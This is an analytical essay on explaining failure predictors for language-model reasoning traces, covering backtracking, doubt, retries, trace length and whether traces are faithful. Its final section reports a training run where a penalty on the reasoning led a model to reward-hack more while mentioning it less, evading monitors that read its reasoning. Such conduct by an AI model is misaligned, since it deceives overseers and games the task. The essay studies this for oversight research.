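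Part of the gain could also come from the choice of traces, because all 240 had ended in a wrong answer. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of answering correctly at some point in a trace. If the trace later fails, the next passage is more likely to have lowered that chance. Going back to the point before the passage restores the average to 30 per cent, whether the passage was a failed branch or an ordinary calculation. A good control would remove equally long passages of successful steps from the same traces. Editing correct traces as well would show whether failed branches sometimes help.

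An advantage of cutting a trace off rather than rewriting it is that all the remaining text is the model's own. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing a sentence in the reasoning of models that had to decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had effects near zero, and the models often ignored or quickly reversed them. New sentences that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects. An experiment that inserts artificial "wait" sentences could therefore find no effect even if genuine backtracking has one.

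The failed-step fraction also combines different kinds of failure. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the state of each problem as Qwen3-8B worked on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems, so a program could check whether an abandoned branch might still have led to a solution. Abandoning a branch that could still have succeeded was associated with only 1.07 times the odds of a wrong answer, compared with other traces of the same length on the same task. It mostly wasted effort, because the model typically spent about a fifth of the trace on other branches before returning to the abandoned one. Deriving a result that the earlier steps did not permit was associated with 2.90 times the odds of a wrong answer.

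Failed branches may therefore do harm mainly because they contain false results. These comparisons match traces by length and task but not by question, so question difficulty may still account for part of the 2.90. Deleting only the false statements from a failed branch could test whether they cause most of the harm.

### Expressed doubt and self-correction

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks, three text-only and three with images. They used GPT-4o to record whether each trace showed behaviours such as expressing doubt, correcting an earlier step or considering alternatives. For each behaviour, they subtracted the accuracy of traces without it from that of traces with it.

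In the pooled text traces, those that expressed doubt (labelled "uncertainty acknowledgment") were right 51.4 per cent of the time and the others 65.3 per cent, a difference of −13.9 points. The difference was larger within each type of model, at −14.5 points for "thinking" models, which are specially trained to reason at length, and −24.4 for the rest, mostly ordinary instruction-following ("instruct") models. Pooling the two types hides part of the association because thinking models wrote most of the doubtful traces and were right more often than the other models, whether or not they expressed doubt.

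For the same-question comparison, two versions of Qwen3-4B each answered 250 mathematics problems eight times. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between traces with and without each behaviour. The pooled columns cover all the text models of each type.

| Behaviour | Thinking, pooled | Thinking, same question | Instruct, pooled | Instruct, same question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
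| Confidence calibration | +76.2 | +30.5 | +83.2 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +16.5 | +26.7 | +5.5 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.6 | +4.8 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −14.5 | +0.6 | −24.4 | −9.4 |

For the thinking model, the difference for expressed doubt is about zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.1 to +3.4 points. This fits the idea that hard questions cause both doubt and failure. If traces are pooled without a measure of difficulty, a partial dependence plot for hedging could rise steeply and still not help anyone tell a good trace from a bad one for the same question. For the instruct model, doubt is still associated with failure.

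The fall from −13.9 to zero isn't due to the method alone, because the pooled figure covers eight models and three benchmarks, while the same-question figure covers one small model on mathematics. Computing a pooled difference from the same 2,000 or so traces would show how much of the fall comes from controlling for question difficulty. The same-question average also seems to include questions that the model always got right, where the difference is zero whatever the trace contains. Feng and colleagues excluded such questions. If they made up half the questions, a difference of −4 points on the rest would become −2 in the average.

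Self-correction shows the opposite pattern, because its advantage is larger among traces for the same question than in the thinking models' pooled traces. Among traces where the labeller had found an error, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to reach the right answer. This resembles the earlier example in which backtracking repairs early mistakes but looks harmful overall. It need not conflict with Feng and colleagues' result for review, because they measured the share of a trace spent on review, and a single successful correction can help even if traces full of checking usually fail.

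The labels are a more serious problem, because GPT-4o saw the right answer to each question when it assigned them. That risks outcome leakage, especially for "confidence calibration", which means that the trace's certainty matches the strength of its reasoning. A labeller that knows an answer is wrong has reason to judge a confident trace badly calibrated. Among the text traces, 99.6 per cent of those with this label reached the right answer, and only 0.6 per cent of those that reached a wrong answer had it.

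Nyandwi and colleagues made several checks:

- Three other models labelled 600 of the traces. They and GPT-4o agreed on 84 to 89 per cent of labels on average.
- People checked 120 traces and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1 per cent of 720 decisions.
- Randomly reversing up to 20 per cent of the labels left the main ranking of behaviours intact.
- Only 3.4 per cent of "lucky guesses", which are right answers from faulty reasoning, had the calibration label, compared with 95.9 per cent of sound traces.
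- A simple classifier could partly recover the calibration label from Qwen3-4B's internal activity, even among correct traces only.

The last two checks show that the label contains more than the final answer. But none of the five checks hides the right answer from the labeller, and random reversals cannot simulate a bias that always favours correct traces. The result for expressed doubt is more reliable, because phrases such as "I'm not sure" are visible in the text whether or not the labeller knows the answer.

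Nyandwi and colleagues also prompted the thinking model to voice doubt at every step. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this raised the share of traces with doubt from 55 to 98 per cent, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.2 per cent. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4 to 46.3 per cent. So forced doubt lowered accuracy, although naturally occurring doubt made no difference between traces for the same question. The prompt also changed much else in the traces, and the calibration label became far less common. Neither the pooled difference nor the same-question difference would have reliably predicted the prompt's effect.

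### Retrying with advice to be concise

Fang and colleagues tried to use their findings to repair failures. They chose traces that were known to be wrong and that were more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average correct trace on at least one of the common predictive features, such as length. The model then tried each problem again with added advice. For CRUXEval, the advice was to reason concisely, because successful runs on that benchmark tended to be more compact.

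| Task | R1: recovered | QwQ: recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRUXEval, single programs | 16 of 20 (80%) | 42 of 65 (65%) |
| CRUXEval, chains of two | 11 of 51 (22%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| CRUXEval, chains of three | 10 of 66 (15%) | 28 of 104 (27%) |
| SAFIM, single programs | 47 of 119 (39%) | 39 of 241 (16%) |
| SAFIM, chains of two | 22 of 106 (21%) | 25 of 397 (6%) |
| SAFIM, chains of three | 13 of 78 (17%) | 13 of 332 (4%) |

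They left out CodeLingua because too few of its traces qualified. In their introduction they report an accuracy improvement of up to 80 per cent, but this is the share of retried failures that succeeded, 16 of the 20. Sixteen more right answers would raise R1's accuracy on the 800 CRUXEval functions from 94 to 96 per cent.

A program in everyday use would have no labels showing which answers were wrong, so it would also retry some correct ones. If a feature is normally distributed, about 2.5 per cent of correct traces have a z-score above 1.96. For R1 on CRUXEval that is about 19 traces, nearly as many as the 20 failures, and using several features would flag more correct traces. Retrying could turn some of these right answers into wrong ones.

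The experiment also has no plain retry, in which the model answers again with the original prompt. Models sometimes fail on problems they usually solve. If R1 solves a function four times out of five, a plain retry after a failure will succeed four times out of five, which is the recovery rate in the first row.

The problems a model fails are harder than average, so its overall success rate is a rough upper limit on the share of them it would solve by simply trying again. The recovery rate is below the overall success rate in ten of the twelve cases. Both exceptions are R1's results on SAFIM chains, where it recovered 21 per cent of pairs and 17 per cent of threes, against overall success rates of 17 and 16 per cent. These gaps are small enough to be chance. Simply trying again might therefore explain all of the recoveries. It might also explain why recovery is usually lower on chains, which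 Fang and colleagues attribute to deeper breakdowns in reasoning.

Rerunning the 20 CRUXEval failures with the original prompt would show how much the advice adds. If 15 recovered, the advice would have added almost nothing. If only five did, that would be strong evidence that the advice helps, but showing that conciseness was the reason would require a third condition with irrelevant advice of the same length. Fang and colleagues don't give the lengths of the retried traces, which would show whether the model followed the advice.

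*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared plain retries with other methods in small code models that could try each problem up to eight times. Plain retries gave the highest success rate at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and did about as well as the best method at 7 billion. Feedback from running the failed program was no better than a placebo. Showing a model its own failed program lowered success by 6 to 7 points in the two smaller models. Fang and colleagues' prompt avoids that harm because it doesn't show the failed attempt, but the study shows how much a retry can achieve without any diagnosis.

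Besides a plain retry, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studies programs that operate robots, includes a control in which some attempts receive feedback from a different failure on the same task. The equivalent for reasoning traces would be to give some looping traces the advice meant for traces that stopped too early. If that advice worked as well as advice about looping, the diagnosis from the trace features would have no added value.

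### Making traces longer or shorter

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) changed the number of reasoning steps. Six models attempted 100 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, 14 of them classed as hard, and wrote their reasoning in numbered steps. The researchers asked for a chain of steps 10 to 100 per cent longer when a model failed, and for progressively shorter chains when it succeeded.

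Lengthening the reasoning chains turned some failures into successes, but success did not rise steadily with the number of steps. On ordinary tasks, two Gemini models improved most with about 50 to 60 per cent more steps and R1 with about 80 per cent more, while Claude 3.7 hardly changed. Successful solutions to ordinary tasks often stayed successful after 10 to 30 per cent of the steps were cut, but solutions to hard tasks rarely did. In one case, cutting a chain from seven steps to four removed the steps for reading and writing a file, and the program failed.

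On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 13.75 steps in successful attempts and 8.10 in failed ones, and the rank correlation between steps and success was 0.79. Lengthening its failed attempts on these tasks produced no gain at any budget. Together, these are the most useful results for interpreting partial dependence curves because they show how a feature can be strongly associated with success even when changing it doesn't help. Both findings are fragile, since there were only 14 hard tasks.

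Xue and colleagues lengthened only failures and shortened only successes. Since failures can't get worse and successes can't improve, chance alone would make longer chains look helpful and shorter ones harmful. Rerunning each attempt with its original number of steps would measure this effect. The smallest changes are also hard to interpret because the chains average about six steps, so a 10 per cent cut is less than one step. Failures on hard tasks after that cut may come mostly from rerunning the attempts rather than shortening them.

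Experiments from 2026 changed length in other ways:

| Study | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) | Forced a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 to reason for longer | Accuracy fell from 53.8% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 48.2% at 12,000–16,000 |
| *Reasoning Shift* (2026) | Added "Wait, let's check everything again" to traces that a long, distracting input had shortened | Accuracy rose for both models tested |
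| Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better* | Allowed 0 to 512 tokens of reasoning before a model chose a software function to call | The best budget was 8 to 16 tokens |
| *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) | Altered a model's internal activity to shorten or prolong its reasoning | Small changes in length moved accuracy by about one point |

The effect of length varied across these results. Extra reasoning helped when something had cut the reasoning short and hurt when the model had already reasoned enough. The best length also depends on the problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest MATH-500 problems to 7,500 for the hardest. A single PDP for length averages over these cases.

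*When More Thinking Hurts* also compares forced long traces with naturally long ones. Accuracy on the naturally long traces fell from 54.2 to 47.3 per cent over the same range of lengths. The paper takes the similar decline as confirmation that long reasoning does harm in normal use too. But naturally long traces probably come from harder problems, so the two declines could have different causes.

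Wang and Reid come closest to isolating length, because they compare traces that follow the same plan. Length made little difference to most reasoning models, though longer traces helped DeepSeek's slightly. In the pairs where DeepSeek's longer trace won, the extra text contained more testing and checking of results. Longer traces also helped some models without special reasoning training on easy school mathematics, by up to 0.079 in accuracy, but not on the harder MATH-500.

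## Does explaining the predictor explain the language model?

A PDP can describe a failure predictor correctly without showing how the language model went wrong. The language model computes with activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes each token. It uses them to write the trace, researchers turn the trace into features, and the predictor turns the features into a probability. The plot describes only the last step. But Fang and colleagues say they trained their forests to understand whether the drops in accuracy on chained programs are "reflected in models' internal logic", which is a question about the activations.

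Reasoning back from a curve to the model takes separate evidence for each step:

| Step | Evidence needed to reason back across it |
| --- | --- |
| Features to predicted risk | The predictor is accurate on held-out traces, and other accurate predictors give similar curves |
| Trace to features | People or other labelling models assign the same labels and build similar trees |
| Computation to trace | The trace reveals what influenced the answer, and changing its content changes the answer |

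Counting the words in a trace is trivial. Labels and trees are harder to derive because they depend on how another model interprets the trace, and the main text of Fang and colleagues' paper reports no human check of either. Suppose a trace has ten segments, and each of the last nine returns to the same piece of code. One model might attach each of the nine to the segment before it, giving a tree with ten levels and a depth per node of 1.0. Another might attach all nine to the opening segment, giving two levels and a depth per node of 0.2. Having two models build trees for the same hundred traces would show how often they disagree like this.

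Even if every reader drew the same tree from a reasoning trace, it would describe only the text. A branch shows that the model wrote down an alternative, but not whether the model was still undecided at that point, which depends on its activations.

### Prediction without a mechanism

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a trace faithfully reflects the model's internal computation. If trace features predict wrong answers in new traces, that is a regularity of the model's behaviour, whatever produces it. A program that flags doubtful answers only needs the regularity to hold. Sourav and Balwani take this position explicitly, looking for signs of failure without assuming that traces are faithful. Thoria and colleagues call the question of faithfulness "orthogonal" to their results.

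On logic formulas, Sourav and Balwani's score for the sequence of steps flagged 80 per cent of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, by a median of 23 sentences. It flagged 78 per cent of OLMo2-13B's wrong traces, but only 36 per cent of Llama3-70B's. For the two smaller models, the score separates wrong traces from correct ones better than chance only near the end of the trace, so the early flags probably include many correct traces. They also developed their successful prompt for unsatisfiable formulas by studying traces alone, so a description of behaviour can suggest a repair.

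The weakness of this defence is that a regularity without a known cause can stop holding without warning. The defence also doesn't support the claims Fang and colleagues make about mechanism. They call thought-trees "structural probes", but a probe in this field is usually a small classifier trained on activations, and their forests receive no activations. They also attribute failures on chained programs to a limit in the models' "working memory", based on their reading of traces in which values get lost between functions.

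Researchers could test the working-memory claim directly. In one of the chained tasks, the first function returns "no" and the second has to process that word. Researchers could use a probe to try to read "no" from the activations while the model works through the second function. If the probe still detected "no" after the model had written down a different value, the model would not have lost the correct value, and the error would have to have another cause.

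### The weatherman and the weather model

Zhao's television forecast example also applies to this problem. A weather model produces the forecast and the weatherman reads it out. Zhao points out that if he reports it faithfully, neither a PDP nor an ALE plot can distinguish his contribution from the weather model's.

This is the extreme case of correlated features. The two sets of forecasts are identical, so a predictor that relies on one agrees every day with a predictor that relies on the other, but their PDPs differ. The boy can still use the forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella.

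In a reasoning model, the activations correspond to the weather model and the trace to the weatherman. The forests use only features of the trace. Their curve for a feature such as backtracking could rise because written backtracks mislead the model, or because uncertainty in the activations leads to both the backtracks and the wrong answer. Separating these explanations requires cases where the trace doesn't match the activations, as when the weatherman misreads the number. Researchers have created such cases by adding something to the question that influences the answer, by altering activations, and by changing the trace but not the question.

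### Do traces reveal what influenced the answer?

This research predates today's reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models could leave a factor that had influenced the answer out of their written reasoning, or plausibly justify a conclusion they had reached in another way. The same year, Lanham and colleagues intervened on written reasoning and found that how much models relied on it varied with the task and model size.

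Training models to reason at length did not remove the problem. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them. R1 is one of the two models whose traces Fang and colleagues analysed.

Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert chose answer A. If a model switches to A when it sees the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch. They kept only the traces that don't mention the hint, and tried to distinguish answers the hint had changed from answers the model would have given anyway. A probe on the activations at the end of the trace did this better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole trace. Another probe, applied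 before the model had written anything, predicted whether the hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5-nano could detect the change from the full trace.

The comparison somewhat favours the activations because the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples. A classifier trained on the text of the traces with the same labels would be a fairer baseline. Still, if a hint can change the answer without leaving an obvious sign in the text, a failure predictor based on trace features may miss the errors the hint causes.

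Finding information in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it. For two of the three models, Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the final activations with more than 86 per cent accuracy, including when the model had ignored the hint.

Altering the activations gives stronger evidence. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the reasoning text was complete, in some cases before it had begun. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace then often contained a justification for the new decision, even though the researchers had caused it.

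### Easy questions and hard ones

Faithfulness also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished traces. They compared a probe on the activations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and judged whether the model had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, long before Gemini could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the two methods rose more closely together.

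Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch by how differently the two accuracies grow over the trace. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount remained even on the harder questions. They suggest that a model's training may at most indirectly encourage it to communicate clearly, so it may not write down a conclusion as soon as it has one.

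This affects how to interpret a curve for length. Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, by stopping each trace as soon as the probe was confident. So on the easy questions, most of a trace can be text that the model writes after its answer has settled. One 3,000-word trace might contain 600 words of work on the answer and another 2,100, but the predictor receives the same length for both. Programming tasks that require following a function step by step are probably closer to GPQA-Diamond, but the study didn't include any.

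The results for backtracking are more encouraging. Backtracks and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the expected answer. This supports treating a high backtrack count as a sign of real uncertainty. The results on timing were inconsistent, so it is less clear whether an individual backtrack coincides with such a shift, but the count may still be informative about the response as a whole.

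### Feeding a model its own unfinished trace

A trace can influence the answer without being a full account of how the model reached it. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested this influence with five open models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Let the model write a complete trace for a multiple-choice question.
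2. Cut the trace after 10 per cent of its tokens, after 20 per cent, and so on.
3. Give the model the question and the shortened trace, end the reasoning there, and record the probability of each answer letter.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was between 31 and 42 per cent with no trace and between 49 and 73 per cent with the full trace. The added text might help just by giving the model more tokens to process, or by putting it into a careful style. Ballon and colleagues therefore replaced the trace with each of three other texts of the same length. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, compared with no trace, across models and both benchmarks.

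| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Its own trace with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the trace's content about the particular question, in order. Length alone and the general style of reasoning add almost nothing.

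Shuffling a trace's tokens leaves their number and variety unchanged but removes most of the trace's benefit. Length and variety therefore cannot be why a trace helps the model, although they may still indicate whether its content is good. Features that describe order, such as how often checking follows exploration, are closer to what makes a trace useful. But a trace for a different question could have the same transition rates, and it would help no more than random tokens.

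Wrong content in a trace also affected answers. For 7 to 11 per cent of GPQA-Diamond questions, the answer was right without a trace but wrong with the full one. Ballon and colleagues also gave one model the first 80 per cent of a trace that had led another, usually weaker, model to a wrong answer. The receiving model repeated that wrong answer in 50 to 66 per cent of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 30 to 57 per cent when it could continue reasoning. These results fit the gain Feng and colleagues saw from removing failed branches, though some questions have a tempting wrong answer that both models might have chosen anyway.

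A failure predictor could find a real pattern with a trivial cause. Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, became less accurate when it received the last tenth of its own trace. In 27 per cent of its traces it had put its answer in a box, a common format for mathematics, and this formatting biased the next token towards the letter A. A predictor trained on these answers would probably learn that boxes raise the risk of failure, and its PDP would correctly show that rise, even if the reasoning before the box was sound.

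Ballon and colleagues state that they do not address faithfulness. Their experiment shows that the content of a trace affects the answer, but not that the model wrote down everything that affected the answer. The hint experiments give reason to doubt that it did.

### Predictors that use activations

Since the trace may leave things out, an obvious alternative is to build the failure predictor on activations. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, did this at Microsoft Research with three signals that need no training. They cut each trace into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the activations within each segment, which gives one point per segment in a space with many dimensions. Call these points h₁ to h_N. The signals describe the path through them:

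- Net change is the distance from h₁ to h_N, divided by N.
- Cumulative change is the total length of the path.
- Aligned change is the average cosine between each step and the straight line from h₁ to h_N, so it is 1 if every step points directly at the end.

Vilas and colleagues compute each signal in every layer of the model and average over the layers. In a two-dimensional example where the path goes through (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the net change is 5/3, or about 1.67, the cumulative change is 7, and the aligned change is 0.70. If the path returns to its starting point after the first step, going through (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 4), the net change falls to 1.25, the cumulative change rises to 11, and the aligned change falls to 0.33.

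Correct traces tended to take more direct paths. Across three models of about 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and route-planning problems), the average AUROC was 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Three measures of the model's confidence in its final answer had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.59.

These numbers are no better than many of the ones for wording and token uncertainty on mathematics, but the models and questions differ, so the comparison shows little. Vilas and colleagues did not compare their signals with a classifier trained on text features from the same traces.

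Such a comparison would be useful because all three signals depend on length. Cumulative change adds up the steps, so it grows with every segment. Net change is divided by the number of segments, so it shrinks unless a longer trace travels further. Aligned change also tends to fall with length. If the steps are equally long and at right angles to each other, aligned change is 0.5 for four steps and 0.25 for sixteen. A word count might therefore contain much of the same information.

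Vilas and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they picked the shortest of five answers, accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average than with a majority vote, and when they chose by their signals, it was 2.6 points higher. But their signal rule accepted an answer only if its signal passed a threshold and otherwise used the majority vote, while the length rule had no such fallback. A better test would be to train one predictor on text features, one on the activation signals and one on both, and measure how much adding the activation signals to the text features raises the AUROC.

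They also trained a random forest on signals from the first 2,000 tokens to choose which of five traces to continue. This used 61 per cent fewer tokens on average than finishing all five, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. A PDP for that forest would avoid the question of whether the trace is faithful, because the features come straight from the activations, but it would still describe a predictor. A curve linking winding paths to failure wouldn't show what the model was computing, or whether straightening the path would correct the answer.

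Activations are also unavailable for many commercial models. Thoria and colleagues chose token probabilities partly for this reason, though for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro these are available only for the 20 most likely tokens. Outside users of a closed model may have only text features to work with.

### When training changes what the model writes

Further training of a language model can make a failure predictor outdated. Thoria and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Devic and colleagues, which found that training for reasoning changes how trace length relates to accuracy. The effect can be much more harmful if training rewards or penalises the trace itself.

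Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks earn a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. But solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

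Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 silent and 888 mentioned. If hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of hacking, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 silent and 801 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half.

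Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visibility of the model's thoughts, which presumably means that the grading ignored those thoughts. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

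The same could happen to any trace feature. If developers penalised long or repetitive traces because a PDP linked them to failure, the model might learn to solve problems more directly, or to make the same mistakes in fewer and more varied words. Some models already have considerable control over their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed yet.

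A PDP would not reveal the change, because redrawing it with the old predictor and the old traces would produce the same plot. Only new traces with known outcomes can show that the predictor no longer works. Developers who want to keep using trace features as warning signs therefore have a reason to leave those features out of the training reward.
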